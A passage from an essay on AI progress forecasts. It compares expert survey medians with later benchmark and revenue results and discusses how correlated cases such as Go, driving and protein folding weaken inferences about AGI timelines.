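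Safe feedback is easy to get in board games but not in driving, and the same difference separates the other cases. Biologists can check a predicted protein structure before relying on it, whereas a misread medical scan can kill someone. Hard mathematics problems with known answers belong with board games because a computer can mark the answers.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the surprises, such as Go, and the disappointments, such as driving. Surveys that set their questions in advance avoid some of that bias. In the Forecasting Research Institute's recent surveys, forecasters mostly underestimated what AI could do.

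According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. The experts were too pessimistic, but the test is too small to show by how much. As a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so the experts had in effect expected about two correct answers in 2026, and the model got five. A model that scores 33% on so few problems could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%.

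In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but not to reach eight hours until 2030. METR published a result of just over three hours before the survey closed. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow from there to eight hours in less than ten months.

In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

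| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
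| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because a new OpenAI model had raised the best score to 24% before some people answered. The revenue result is more relevant to driverless cars, which were years late in getting paying customers. AI companies earned almost twice what even a group of optimists had expected. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but tripling the corrected figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

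Revenue doesn't show that the models can work alone, since customers also pay for assistants they have to supervise, as they did for driver assistance during the stall. The survey also doesn't show which AGI dates to believe, because people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected them later.

Few long-range forecasts can be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and those were the short-term ones.

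### Cases that share a cause

Driving, radiology, Go, translation, protein structure and mathematics look like six pieces of evidence, but they aren't independent. All of them relied on neural networks trained on similar chips during the same investment boom. If k cases are all correlated with one another to the same degree, r, their average is as informative as the average of

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, six cases are worth about 1.7. The 0.5 is only a guess, but any substantial correlation makes a success rate calculated from these fields much less reliable than it looks.

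Shared causes are more useful for explaining why the fields differed. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so one corporate group produced AlphaGo, AlphaFold, a leading translation service and Waymo. All four had access to plenty of money and some of the world's best neural-network researchers, so a lack of either is unlikely to explain Waymo's slower progress. The task itself is a more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo also had to buy cars and obtain permits.

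Dependence also matters for AGI, especially when the definition requires success in every occupation. If 20 occupations each have an 80% chance of being automated by a certain year, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 will be automated is just over 1%. If a single shared cause decides all 20 outcomes, the chance is 80%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to produce a low number, but defend their estimate on the grounds that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Using conditional probabilities is right, but it requires judging how much success in one step helps with the next.

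The same obstacle could hold back many occupations, and removing it could help them all. Similarly, Google researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it later helped with driving.
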